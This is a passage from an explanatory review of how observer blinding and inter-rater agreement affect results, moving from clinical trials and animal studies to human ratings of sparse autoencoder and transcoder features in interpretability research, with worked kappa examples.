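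Van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013) found a much larger gap in a narrower field. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* reviewed 79 studies in which researchers put ants together and recorded whether they fought. Biologists expect ants to tolerate nestmates and be hostile to ants from other nests. Signs of aggression can be as slight as an ant opening its jaws or recoiling, so the observer often has to decide whether a movement counts. Only 29% of the studies were blind. Some aggression between nestmates was reported in 73% of the blind studies and 21% of the others. The average difference in aggression between nestmates and strangers was 1.38 standard deviations in the blind studies and 2.76 in the others.

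The ant studies differed in species and methods as well as blinding, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect this pattern if observers who knew which ants were nestmates tended to overlook behaviour that contradicted the theory. A person rating a feature could likewise overlook snippets that do not fit its label.

Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, looked for the same effect across evolutionary biology. Blind studies were too rare for the usual comparison within meta-analyses, so the team searched for a similar unblinded experiment to match each blind one they found, until they had 93 pairs. In 73 cases, the first comparable paper they found was unblinded, even though they thought essentially all of the experiments should have been blind. They extracted the effect sizes blind and could use 83 of the pairs.

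The unblinded study had the larger effect in 53 pairs, significantly more than half. After adjusting for the number of authors, Holman and colleagues estimated the average gap at 0.29 standard deviations (0.025 to 0.55). Their model put the average effect at 1.36 without blinding and 1.07 with it, so their headline figure is that effects were 27% larger without blinding. The same calculation at the two ends of the interval gives about 2% and 68%. They describe the 27% as comparable to estimates from clinical trials, which range from 22% to 68%. But some of those percentages refer to odds ratios and others to differences in scores, so the similarity may be partly accidental.

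Matching removes many, but not all, differences between studies. Among the papers whose sample size the team could identify, the blind studies averaged about 66 subjects and the unblinded ones about 39, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so if journals prefer significant results, published small studies will tend to show exaggerated effects whether or not anyone was blind.

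Holman and colleagues also ran a much broader analysis. They used a program to pick out likely experiments from 870,962 open-access papers and classified a paper as blind if it used the word "blind" or a close variant. In 7,644 papers that gave exact p-values, they found no clear difference between blind and unblinded work. In an overlapping set of 12,710 papers, the proportion of p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, was higher in papers classified as unblinded. The model's coefficient for blinding was 0.12 on the log-odds scale, which is a difference of only two or three percentage points because nearly four-fifths of p-values were below the threshold.

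The text-mining result is hard to interpret because a paper that never mentions blinding may not have needed it. Papers that didn't need blinding, such as those using mathematical models or automatic measurements, would count as unblinded, and including them could hide a real effect among studies that depend on human judgement. The matched pairs are better evidence, although there are far fewer of them.

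### Why the estimates disagree

Comparisons between trials are prone to confounding. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Such differences could exaggerate an estimate such as 0.82, but they can't easily explain why MetaBLIND found no effect. Adjusting separately for concealment, missing data, trial size and patient blinding gave RORs between 1.02 and 1.04.

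Confounding can also hide bias. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad range of patients who do not always follow the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Suppose using unblinded assessors multiplies the odds ratio by 0.80, but the treatment works less well in those trials, so the true odds ratio there is 1.25 times higher. The ROR would then be 0.80 × 1.25 = 1.00, and the comparison would show no bias. Nobody has shown that this happened in MetaBLIND, but the adjustments would not have ruled it out.

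A related difficulty is that researchers may take more care over blinding when they believe an outcome is easy to influence. The comparison can only use meta-analyses that include both blinded and unblinded trials, so it excludes those in which every trial was blinded for this reason. The remaining meta-analyses may therefore cover the cases where blinding matters least.

Poor reporting of blinding, which Kahan and colleagues found to be common, would also make a real effect look smaller. If a fraction *p* of the trials in each group has the wrong label, the logarithm of the ROR is multiplied by about 1 − 2*p*. Mislabelling one trial in five would turn a true ROR of 0.64 into an estimate of about 0.77. To reach 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval, about a third of the trials in each group would have to be mislabelled. The team checked each trial twice, so errors on that scale seem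 unlikely to be the whole explanation, but smaller errors could combine with confounding to hide a moderate bias. Blinding that fails during a trial has a similar effect, because assessors who have guessed the treatments still count as blind.

Mixing objective and subjective outcomes probably explains much of the null result in Page and colleagues' synthesis, and it fits the results from BRANDO and the animal experiments. It does not explain the MetaBLIND result, because that study's analysis of assessor blinding excluded deaths and automatic laboratory tests. However, MetaBLIND defined "subjective" broadly, and 155 of the 397 trials in the analysis had low-subjectivity outcomes, such as heart rate.

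The remaining possibility is that assessors are biased in different directions and their errors cancel. The eye-infection trials in which doctors seemed to favour the established intravenous drug are a likely example. In the animal data, estimates for individual reviews ranged from −0.66 in emergency medicine to 0.34 for the stroke drug piracetam. When Hirst and colleagues ignored the direction of each difference, the average rose from 0.01 to 0.08. They warn that chance alone produces some of this increase. Even without any bias, an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 would differ from zero by 0.08 on average, so the figure is weak evidence for cancellation. The original estimates also varied more than chance would predict, which is better evidence, though differences between experiments other than blinding could be responsible.

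Moustgaard and colleagues tried to keep opposite biases from cancelling out by excluding meta-analyses in which they could not tell which treatment was the new one. They also looked separately at trials that compared a treatment with a placebo, no treatment or standard care, in which most assessors probably favored the same side. The ROR was still 1.01 (0.85 to 1.21). They estimated that average bias varied little between meta-analyses, with a standard deviation of 0.09 on the log scale. If the overall average is 1, about two-thirds of meta-analyses would have RORs between 0.91 and 1.09. But the interval for that standard deviation extends to 0.31, which would widen the range to 0.73 to 1.36. Some fields could therefore have serious bias even if MetaBLIND's average is correct.

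None of these explanations convincingly accounts for MetaBLIND's results. The paired trials are still the better evidence on whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's verdict, but MetaBLIND is better evidence that a lack of blinding poorly predicts how exaggerated an ordinary trial's result will be.

### When authors rate their own features

The null average in clinical trials offers only limited reassurance to researchers who rate features from their own SAE. MetaBLIND sorted trials by the type of outcome and by who was blind, but not by how much the assessors wanted the treatment to work. Its average may include many assessors who did not care about the result, while people who develop a new method nearly always do. The trial assessors also had more guidance than a person usually has when deciding whether 20 snippets share a clear meaning. Even the Hamilton scale, which MetaBLIND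 put in its most subjective group, specifies which symptoms to ask about and how to score them.

Clinical trials also have control groups, which cancel much of the error when an assessor is equally generous to all patients. Many feature ratings have no comparison group. For example, a paper might report only that 70% of its SAE's features are interpretable. If a generous rater passed ten features in every hundred that a stricter judge would have failed, the stricter figure would have been 60%. The ROR measures bias in a comparison between treatments, so a null result in MetaBLIND is weak evidence against this kind of inflation.

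MetaBLIND's null result is evidence against the strongest claims for blinding. If every unblinded judge exaggerated effects as much as the average one in Hróbjartsson's 2012 review, MetaBLIND should probably have detected it, even with some mislabelled trials. So there is no reason to assume that every unblinded feature rating is inflated.

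## What have blinded ratings of features found so far?

In several interpretability studies, people rated features without knowing where they came from. In most of the studies that compared SAE features with neurons, raters found the SAE features much easier to interpret. When researchers compared one feature-finding method with another, the differences were usually small, and the samples were too small to measure them well. None of the studies described here also had people rate the same features knowing their source, so none yields an equivalent of the ROR.

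### The first blinded rating, in 2023

After presenting a few features in detail, Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether the rest were as easy to interpret. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random set of features and neurons blind.

For each item, the team divided the range from zero to maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the item as a whole and then scored each sampled interval against it. This came to 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or two to three per item. The rubric, which Jermyn had helped to write, worked like this:

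| What the annotator scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit the interpretation | 0 to 5 |
| How well the tokens made more likely by the feature fit it | 0 to 3 |
| Whether any of those output tokens that did not fit had clearly separate effect sizes | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth item applies only when the third falls short of a perfect score. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but described this threshold as very subjective.

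Even with the labels removed, the content of a display could have revealed which items were neurons. The authors expected neurons to be polysemantic, so an item that was active on unrelated topics was probably a neuron, and Jermyn would have known that. This clue can't be removed, because the mix of topics is what the rater has to judge. Clinical trials have a similar problem when a drug works so well that assessors can tell who received it. A rater who decides early that an item is "just a neuron" may stop looking for a theme, which would widen the gap in ratings between features and neurons.

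Such guesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale, since a rater has to notice the jumble before making the guess. The team also had a language model use its explanations of features and neurons to predict which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance. That test has weaknesses too, but Jermyn's expectations could not have affected the score.

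Bricken and colleagues excluded some of the worst features from the rating. Of the 4,096 features, they left out 168 that were never active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million. They remark elsewhere that almost none of the very rare features were interpretable. Including the 292 would barely have changed the median, but it would have lowered any estimate of the share of interpretable features.

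### Two later comparisons with neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate features and neurons from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. For each feature or neuron, raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and example texts. Raters then wrote a description and gave separate scores for interpretability and the complexity of the concept.

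Raters gave randomly chosen features an average interpretability score of 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. Features in circuits scored higher. The 30 features with the largest effects averaged 62.3 in a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects and 81.5 in a circuit for guessing people's professions from short biographies. The corresponding neurons scored 30.2 and 36.0.

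Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety, although they call them "crowdworkers", which suggests people with no stake in the outcome. The raters had probably heard that SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons. Marks and colleagues do not report whether the raters knew which items were SAE features and which were neurons, so it would be wrong to count these ratings as blind.

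Even if the labels were hidden, raters might have been able to tell neurons from SAE features. Some neurons in this study can have negative activations, while SAE features are normally either inactive or positive. For example, one sample neuron in the paper is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others. If the rating page showed negative values, a machine learning researcher could have immediately recognised a neuron.

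Expectations about SAEs are less likely to explain the difference between the circuit features and the random ones, because both came from SAEs. The choice of task may explain some of it, since many features in the profession circuit respond to things that are easy to describe, like women's names or words about nursing. Marks and colleagues also noticed that raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. That habit would favour the profession features over those for verb agreement.

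*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) dealt more directly with the raters' stake in the results. It studies image models that process an image as a grid of small patches. For each layer, the authors randomly drew 640 displays from a mixture of SAE features and neurons. They rated these blind as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), and added a brief explanation. Because they worried that their familiarity with the field might bias them, they also recruited 16 non-expert participants.

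Both groups found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. This is better evidence than Jermyn's ratings that the gap does not come from researchers' hopes. An author can guess that a messy display shows a neuron and rate it lower, but a participant who has never heard of SAEs has no reason to. The first experiment's blinding does not cover the authors' later labels for about 6,600 features, because they inspected only features, grouped similar ones and refined their interpretations by checking each other's work.

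### Comparing one method with another in 2024

By 2024, researchers had begun to use blinded ratings to compare new feature-finding methods with existing ones. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced gated SAEs to fix a flaw in ordinary SAEs, which tend to underestimate how strongly their features are active because training penalises feature activity. A gated SAE decides separately which features are active and how strong they are, and training penalises only the first decision. Gated SAEs reconstructed the model's activity better with the same number of active features, but the team also needed to check that those features still made sense to people.

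The SAEs came from several layers of two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and from three sites within each layer. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia, and seven judged 192 from Gemma. Each rater saw features in random order, without being told the type of SAE, the layer or the site. Raters wrote an explanation of the feature if they found one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. They relied mainly on the examples with the highest activation.

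The blinding was incomplete because a debugging problem led raters to judge the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which site those features came from. The paper does not say that they knew which features were gated, which was the main thing the blinding had to hide. The analysis also compared gated and ordinary features from the same model, layer, site and rater, so a rater who was harsh on all attention features would have lowered the scores of both groups.

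With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than ordinary ones, equivalent to 13 in every 100 features moving up one step. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test gave p = .060. A conventional 95% interval would extend slightly below zero. The results for each model were less certain, with intervals of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable to ordinary ones, but could not say definitively whether gated features were better.

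*Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared gated SAEs with two other designs, TopK and JumpReLU. Five people gave blinded ratings of features from 81 SAEs, with three SAEs for each combination of design, layer and site. The raters saw examples from the full range of activation, which is a stricter test than looking mainly at the strongest activations. The distributions of ratings were similar for all three designs. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied the release of a large collection of SAEs, also reports "little discernible difference" between the designs, but it describes the same ratings and so is not a replication.

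Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared transcoders with SAEs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They shuffled together 50 random features each from a transcoder and an SAE trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and recorded whether they could see a pattern. They looked up whether each feature came from the transcoder or the SAE only after judging all 100.

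| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The transcoder did better by three features, or six percentage points. A standard 95% interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +22 points, so the data are compatible with a moderate advantage for SAEs or a large one for transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues would have needed about 720 features of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later found higher automated scores for transcoders, so there may be a real difference that 50 features per group were too few to detect.

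The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues describe 6 of the interpretable transcoder features and 16 of the SAE features as "context-free", because they seemed to be active on a single token whatever the surrounding text. If someone excluded these features as uninteresting, 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features would remain, a difference of 26 points with an interval of roughly 7 to 45. The conclusion would then change from "about equal" to "transcoders are clearly better". Blinding the rater does not prevent bias if the analyst chooses between these two definitions after learning which features came from which source. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the more cautious reading and wrote that the two kinds of feature were about equally interpretable.

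### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

The early advantage of SAE features over neurons has not appeared in every later study. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers need SAEs. The output of a language model's feed-forward layer is already a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, and these can be treated as features without further training. The team shuffled 200 features from four sources, hid their sources and had one annotator judge their quality. Features for a recognisable concept were almost as easy to find among the model's own neurons as among the SAE features.

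Ye and colleagues' result is difficult to reconcile with Bricken and colleagues' median ratings of 0 for neurons and 12 for features. Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer model and examined the whole range of activation, while Ye and colleagues used larger models and a different rating task. Any of these differences could matter, and individual judgment could too, since each study had only one annotator. Both ratings were blind, so the contrast cannot simply come from one team having seen the labels.

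*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026) used blinded ratings to test which of three ways of picturing a feature makes its meaning clearest. The researchers applied all three to the same 100 features from an image model, chosen at random from those with high activation. MACO adjusts the pixels of an image until the feature is strongly active. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that activate the feature. EnergyDPS, which the paper introduces, steers an image generator directly towards such pictures.

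The raters, four people plus GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw only a grid of four pictures at a time. They described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 ("cannot really be seen") to 4 ("very clear"). Their average scores were as follows:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
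| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six put EnergyDPS first, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 points for the first person to 2.55 for the third. The order of the other two methods is less clear. DiffExplainer is slightly ahead of MACO in the paper's combined human scores, at 1.95 to 1.92, but MACO is ahead in a simple average of the four people's scores in the table, at 2.02 to 1.79. The two results may differ because some people rated more grids than others and so counted for more in the combined scores.

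The three methods produce images in different styles. MACO often leaves fine, unnatural textures, while the image generator behind EnergyDPS makes images that look more like photographs. Anyone who knew the methods could probably have told their images apart without labels. The paper calls its four raters independent, which would limit any bias from this, but it does not describe who they were. The rubric may also have favoured EnergyDPS, because its criteria include visually informative images as well as a clear shared concept. A rater who preferred realistic images would then score EnergyDPS higher, even without knowing which method made them.

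Other recent studies give people a task with a right answer. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each worked through 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation without knowing which method had produced it, and picked which of two similar texts activated the feature. They chose correctly more often with explanations from the new method than with those from other methods. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 features from an ordinary SAE and a modified one would be active.

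The account of the *C²R* task does not mention blinding. This matters less than it would in a study of opinions, because a person who favors one method can rate its features generously but cannot make a wrong prediction right. Knowing the method could still affect how hard someone tries. These tasks also measure whether an explanation helps a person predict activation, which is narrower than a general judgment that a feature is interpretable.

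Researchers also use blinded people to check automated scores. *From Input to Output* deliberately chose 40 features with low, middling and high automated scores from across the model's layers. With only high-scoring features, the raters could easily have agreed with the system by approving everything. The scores matched each of the two raters' pass-or-fail decisions on more than 92% of the features.

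### An inspection without a comparison

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained transcoders on a model that predicts a cell's type from a list of its active genes. They drew 20 features at random from one layer, leaving out those that were almost never active. They counted a feature as interpretable if it was consistently active on tokens from a specific gene or gene family, and 7 of the 20 met this criterion.

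The paper reports neither blinding nor the number of judges. There was only one group, so there was no method name to hide, but the judges presumably knew that every item was a feature from their own transcoder. The items included no neurons or meaningless controls to show how often the judges would have found a gene family by chance. The sample was also small, and 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

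Hosokawa and colleagues list all 20 verdicts, so readers can see how much room for judgement the criterion left. A feature active on the "X" in the genes YBX1 and YBX3 passed, but one active on the "OCK" in ROCK1 and ROCK2 failed. A feature active on "AA" in HSP90AA1 passed, while one active on "20" in ZBTB20 failed. The judges may have had good reasons that a one-line summary doesn't show. But different decisions on these four borderline features could have put the result anywhere from 5 out of 20 (25%) to 9 out of 20 (45%).

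A reader cannot tell whether the judges tended to pass or fail borderline features, but none of this suggests that they were too generous. They failed 13 of their own features, and a team that wanted a flattering number could have defended a higher one.

### How common is blinding?

These studies cannot show how often interpretability researchers blind their raters, because papers that mention blinding are easier to find than papers in which someone looked at a few dashboards and wrote down an impression. Kahan and colleagues could estimate this rate for clinical trials because they started with trials that needed an assessor, whether or not the authors mentioned blinding. A comparable estimate for interpretability would have to start with all papers in which people judged features.

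Such a count would also need to record what each study withheld from its raters, which is not always clear from the paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their study both "double-blind" and "blinded". Marks and colleagues describe in detail what they showed raters but don't state what the raters knew.

### Why small differences do not show that blinding worked

Blinded ratings showed a very large gap in 2023 and small ones in 2024. The studies were comparing different things, so the drop doesn't show that better blinding removed an exaggerated effect. Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons, while the 2024 studies mostly compared one kind of SAE with another. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model may well be about equally interpretable, in which case an honest rater would find little difference with or without labels.

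The blinded result alone can't show whether labels influence raters, because testing that requires showing the labels to some raters and hiding them from others. Suppose Dunefsky and colleagues had also asked equally skilled people to rate the same 100 features with the sources visible, and this second group had found 45 transcoder features and 33 SAE features interpretable. The gap would have been 12 features with labels and 3 without, which would be some evidence that the labels had influenced the verdicts. If the second group had instead found 41 and 38, as the blinded raters did, there would be no sign of such an influence.

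The teams may not have needed a large difference, either. Dunefsky and colleagues valued transcoders mainly because they make circuits easier to trace, so they only had to show that the features were no worse than an SAE's. Gated SAEs already had an advantage in reconstructing the model's activity. A rater who wanted these papers to succeed would have been satisfied with a tie, and unblinded ratings might also have produced one.

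A small difference can also come from an easy test. When Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the most strongly activating texts, they rated 49 of 50 transcoder features and 46 of 50 SAE features as at least possibly interpretable. Because so few features failed, the test could show little difference between the methods. Careless or inconsistent ratings also make differences look smaller. If a rater gets one verdict in five wrong at random for both methods, a true gap of 15 percentage points shrinks to 9 on average. A blinded study with noisy raters will therefore tend to report that two methods are similar even when one is better.

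## Do raters agree, and what does their agreement show?

*Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which people who rate the same features independently reach the same verdict. Low reliability is a sign of careless raters or a vague question, but high reliability is harder to interpret because raters who share an expectation may make the same mistakes.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when raters guess. If two people each call 90% of features interpretable at random, without looking at the dashboards, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

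Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered labels, and Fleiss's kappa handles more raters. For ordered ratings, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more than small ones. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4.

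Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Researchers can choose how to measure disagreement, so alpha works for labels, ordered ratings and numerical scores. It also allows for missing ratings, which helps when each person rates only some of the features. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, and researchers use it when one label is much more common than the others.

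Researchers usually measure agreement on numerical scores, such as the 0-to-100 ratings that Marks and colleagues collected, with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the features. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by constant gaps between raters. If one person scores every feature 20 points higher than another does, their scores correlate perfectly, but an intraclass correlation that counts that gap as disagreement will be lower.

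None of these measures applies directly to free-text descriptions, because two descriptions can mean nearly the same thing without sharing any words, as "apologies" and "expressions of regret" do. Researchers can sort descriptions into categories and then calculate kappa or alpha. They can also ask someone who doesn't know who wrote the descriptions to judge which ones match, then compare how often descriptions of the same feature match with how often descriptions of different features do.

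In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) asked seven people from outside the project to describe five groups of texts for each of eight features. Each participant then rated how similar their own five descriptions were. For one feature the average was 0.90 out of 1, which the paper calls "strong human agreement". This shows that participants tended to see one theme across the five groups, but not that they all saw the same theme, since one person could have written about dates five times and another about deadlines.

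### Two studies with 84% agreement

Suppose two raters judge 100 features in each of two studies. About half of the features seem interpretable to them in the first study, and most do in the second.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Both say interpretable | 42 | 82 |
| Only the first rater does | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second rater does | 8 | 8 |
| Neither does | 42 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
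| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

In the first study, each rater calls 50 features interpretable, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.68. In the second, each rater calls 90 features interpretable, which raises the agreement expected by chance to 0.82. Kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.11, barely better than chance.

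With two labels, chance agreement in AC1 is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of features that the raters call interpretable. In the second study, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. AC1 is based on the assumption that people guess mainly on difficult items, so most of their agreement on easy ones is real.

Both statistics fit the second study. The raters agree on most features, as AC1 suggests, but they hardly agree on which features fail. Each rejected ten, and only two were the same. This may not matter much if a study aims to estimate roughly how many features are interpretable. It matters a lot when comparing two methods that both do well, because the comparison then depends on the few features that fail. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, found one uninterpretable transcoder feature and four uninterpretable SAE features. If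 another rater would have rejected mostly different features, that gap is very weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

A common rule of thumb, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. This doesn't solve the problem, because the first study passes and the second fails even though the raters disagreed on 16 features in both. Kappa is also undefined if both raters approve every feature, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). If a paper reports the four counts, readers can calculate whichever statistic they want.

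Percentage agreement can also look much better than a correlation based on the same predictions. In *C²R*, people and a language model predicted when features would be active, and their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the feature scores calculated from those predictions correlated at only 0.74. When most predictions are easy, the few that differ can greatly affect how the features rank.

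### Finding the intruder

In most rating studies nobody knows the correct verdict, so agreement is one of the few checks available. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a task with a right answer. A rater sees five short texts, four of which activate the same feature. The rater has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. If the feature has a clear meaning, the four texts should share something that the intruder lacks. A rater who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

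The display highlights the words that activate the feature in the four texts, and random words in the intruder text. The four texts activate the feature about equally strongly, but the rater doesn't know how strongly. Paulo and Belrose also mixed questions about different features so that raters would learn less about each feature from earlier questions.

The study used 56 features from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Human accuracy averaged 65%, or 78% when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. An expanded version of the study, Paulo and Belrose (2026), found almost the same average accuracy, 64%, on 105 features.

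The human raters were the authors, who presumably hoped that the features would make sense. As in the prediction tasks, a rater's hopes can't change which answer is correct, but knowing how the test works might help the rater find it. A rater who knows that the intruder's highlights are random can look for highlights that seem out of place, even without understanding what the other texts have in common.

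On a set of 40 features, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.93. Features that were easy for one rater were usually easy for the other. But each rater answered only three to five questions per feature, and someone who finds 65% of intruders in the long run has a 44% chance of finding no more than two out of four. A correlation of 0.87 is surprisingly high for scores that depend so much on luck. It would be easier to explain if both raters answered the same questions, since an unusually obvious intruder would raise both scores. Some of the correlation would then come from the choice of texts rather than the features.

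Paulo and Belrose also gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85 on the 56 features and 0.83 on the 105. On the set of 40, its scores agreed more closely with one person's (0.86) than with the other's (0.69).

### Agreement in two studies from 2026

In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated 40 explanations of how a feature's inputs relate to its effects on the model's output. They scored each explanation's plausibility from 1 to 5, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84. With 4 as the pass mark, they agreed on 37 of the 40, for a kappa of 0.83. The deliberate mix of good and bad explanations raised this kappa. If both researchers had passed about nine in ten, the same three disagreements would have given a kappa of roughly 0.6.

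The raters agreed less often when they classified how a feature's inputs and outputs were related. The options were the same concept, different but connected concepts, or concepts with no coherent connection. The raters chose the same label for 28 features (70%), and kappa was 0.576.

Those two figures imply that the disagreements were systematic. If both researchers had used the three labels at the same rates, 70% agreement could not have produced a kappa above 0.55. With 40 features, a kappa of 0.576 is possible only if one researcher used a particular label 12 more times than the other, which means the same researcher chose that label in all 12 disagreements. Working alone, each researcher might have seemed perfectly consistent, but their estimates of how common that label is would have differed by 30 percentage points.

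*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) compared five methods of explaining neurons in two image models, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as raters. Workers saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. The team then calculated how well these selections correlated with the neuron's activity, so workers didn't have to judge whether an explanation was good. The main study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, with 180 images per pair and three workers per image, and cost $2,160.

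| Raters and task | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Workers, main study, ResNet-50 model | 0.27 |
| Workers, main study, ViT model | 0.19 |
| Workers, test on ten neurons with known image labels | 0.40 |
| Three of the authors, same ten neurons | 0.77 |

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to poor-quality responses and partly to ambiguous tasks. One method sometimes produced the explanation "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a rater could look for in an image. The authors agreed with each other much more than the workers did. They were probably more careful, but three colleagues may also share assumptions about borderline images that outsiders don't.

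In the test on ten neurons, the team could also check answers against existing image labels, and the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. If each worker had made mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.29. The actual value of 0.40 suggests that workers often made the same mistakes, perhaps because some images were confusing or mislabeled. Or nearly all the mistakes may have been of one kind, such as overlooking the concept when it was there. If workers did share mistakes, they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

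### Reliable but wrong

Ratings are reliable if different raters give the same verdicts, and valid if the verdicts measure what they are supposed to. Suppose a rubric, applied exactly as written, would pass 50 of a new SAE's 100 features and fail the other 50, of which 20 are obvious failures and 30 are borderline cases.

Two researchers rate all the features, knowing that they come from the new SAE and expecting it to do well. They get the clear cases right, but each gives 27 of the 30 borderline features the benefit of the doubt. The three that one researcher rejects are different from the three that the other rejects.

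Now suppose two blinded raters with no expectations judge the same features carelessly. Each gets one verdict in five wrong at random, whether the feature is good or bad.

| | Shared expectation | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the feature | 74 | 34 |
| Only the first rater does | 3 | 16 |
| Only the second rater does | 3 | 16 |
| Both fail the feature | 20 | 34 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 68% |
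| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Share each rater passes | 77% | 50% |
| Correct share | 50% | 50% |

The researchers with the shared expectation have a kappa that most readers would call strong, but they overestimate the share of interpretable features by 27 percentage points. The careless raters get the share right despite a poor kappa, because their mistakes cancel out. Their judgments of individual features would still be unreliable, and their mistakes cancel exactly only because half of the features are good. If 90 out of 100 were good, the same error rate would lower the apparent share to 74%.

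Adding a third rater to the careless pair and taking the majority vote would cut their error rate from 20% to about 10%, but a third researcher with the same expectation as the other two would not correct them.

### What happens when researchers compare methods

Raters' random mistakes make real differences between methods harder to detect. If raters get one verdict in five wrong, researchers need nearly three times as many features to detect the same difference.

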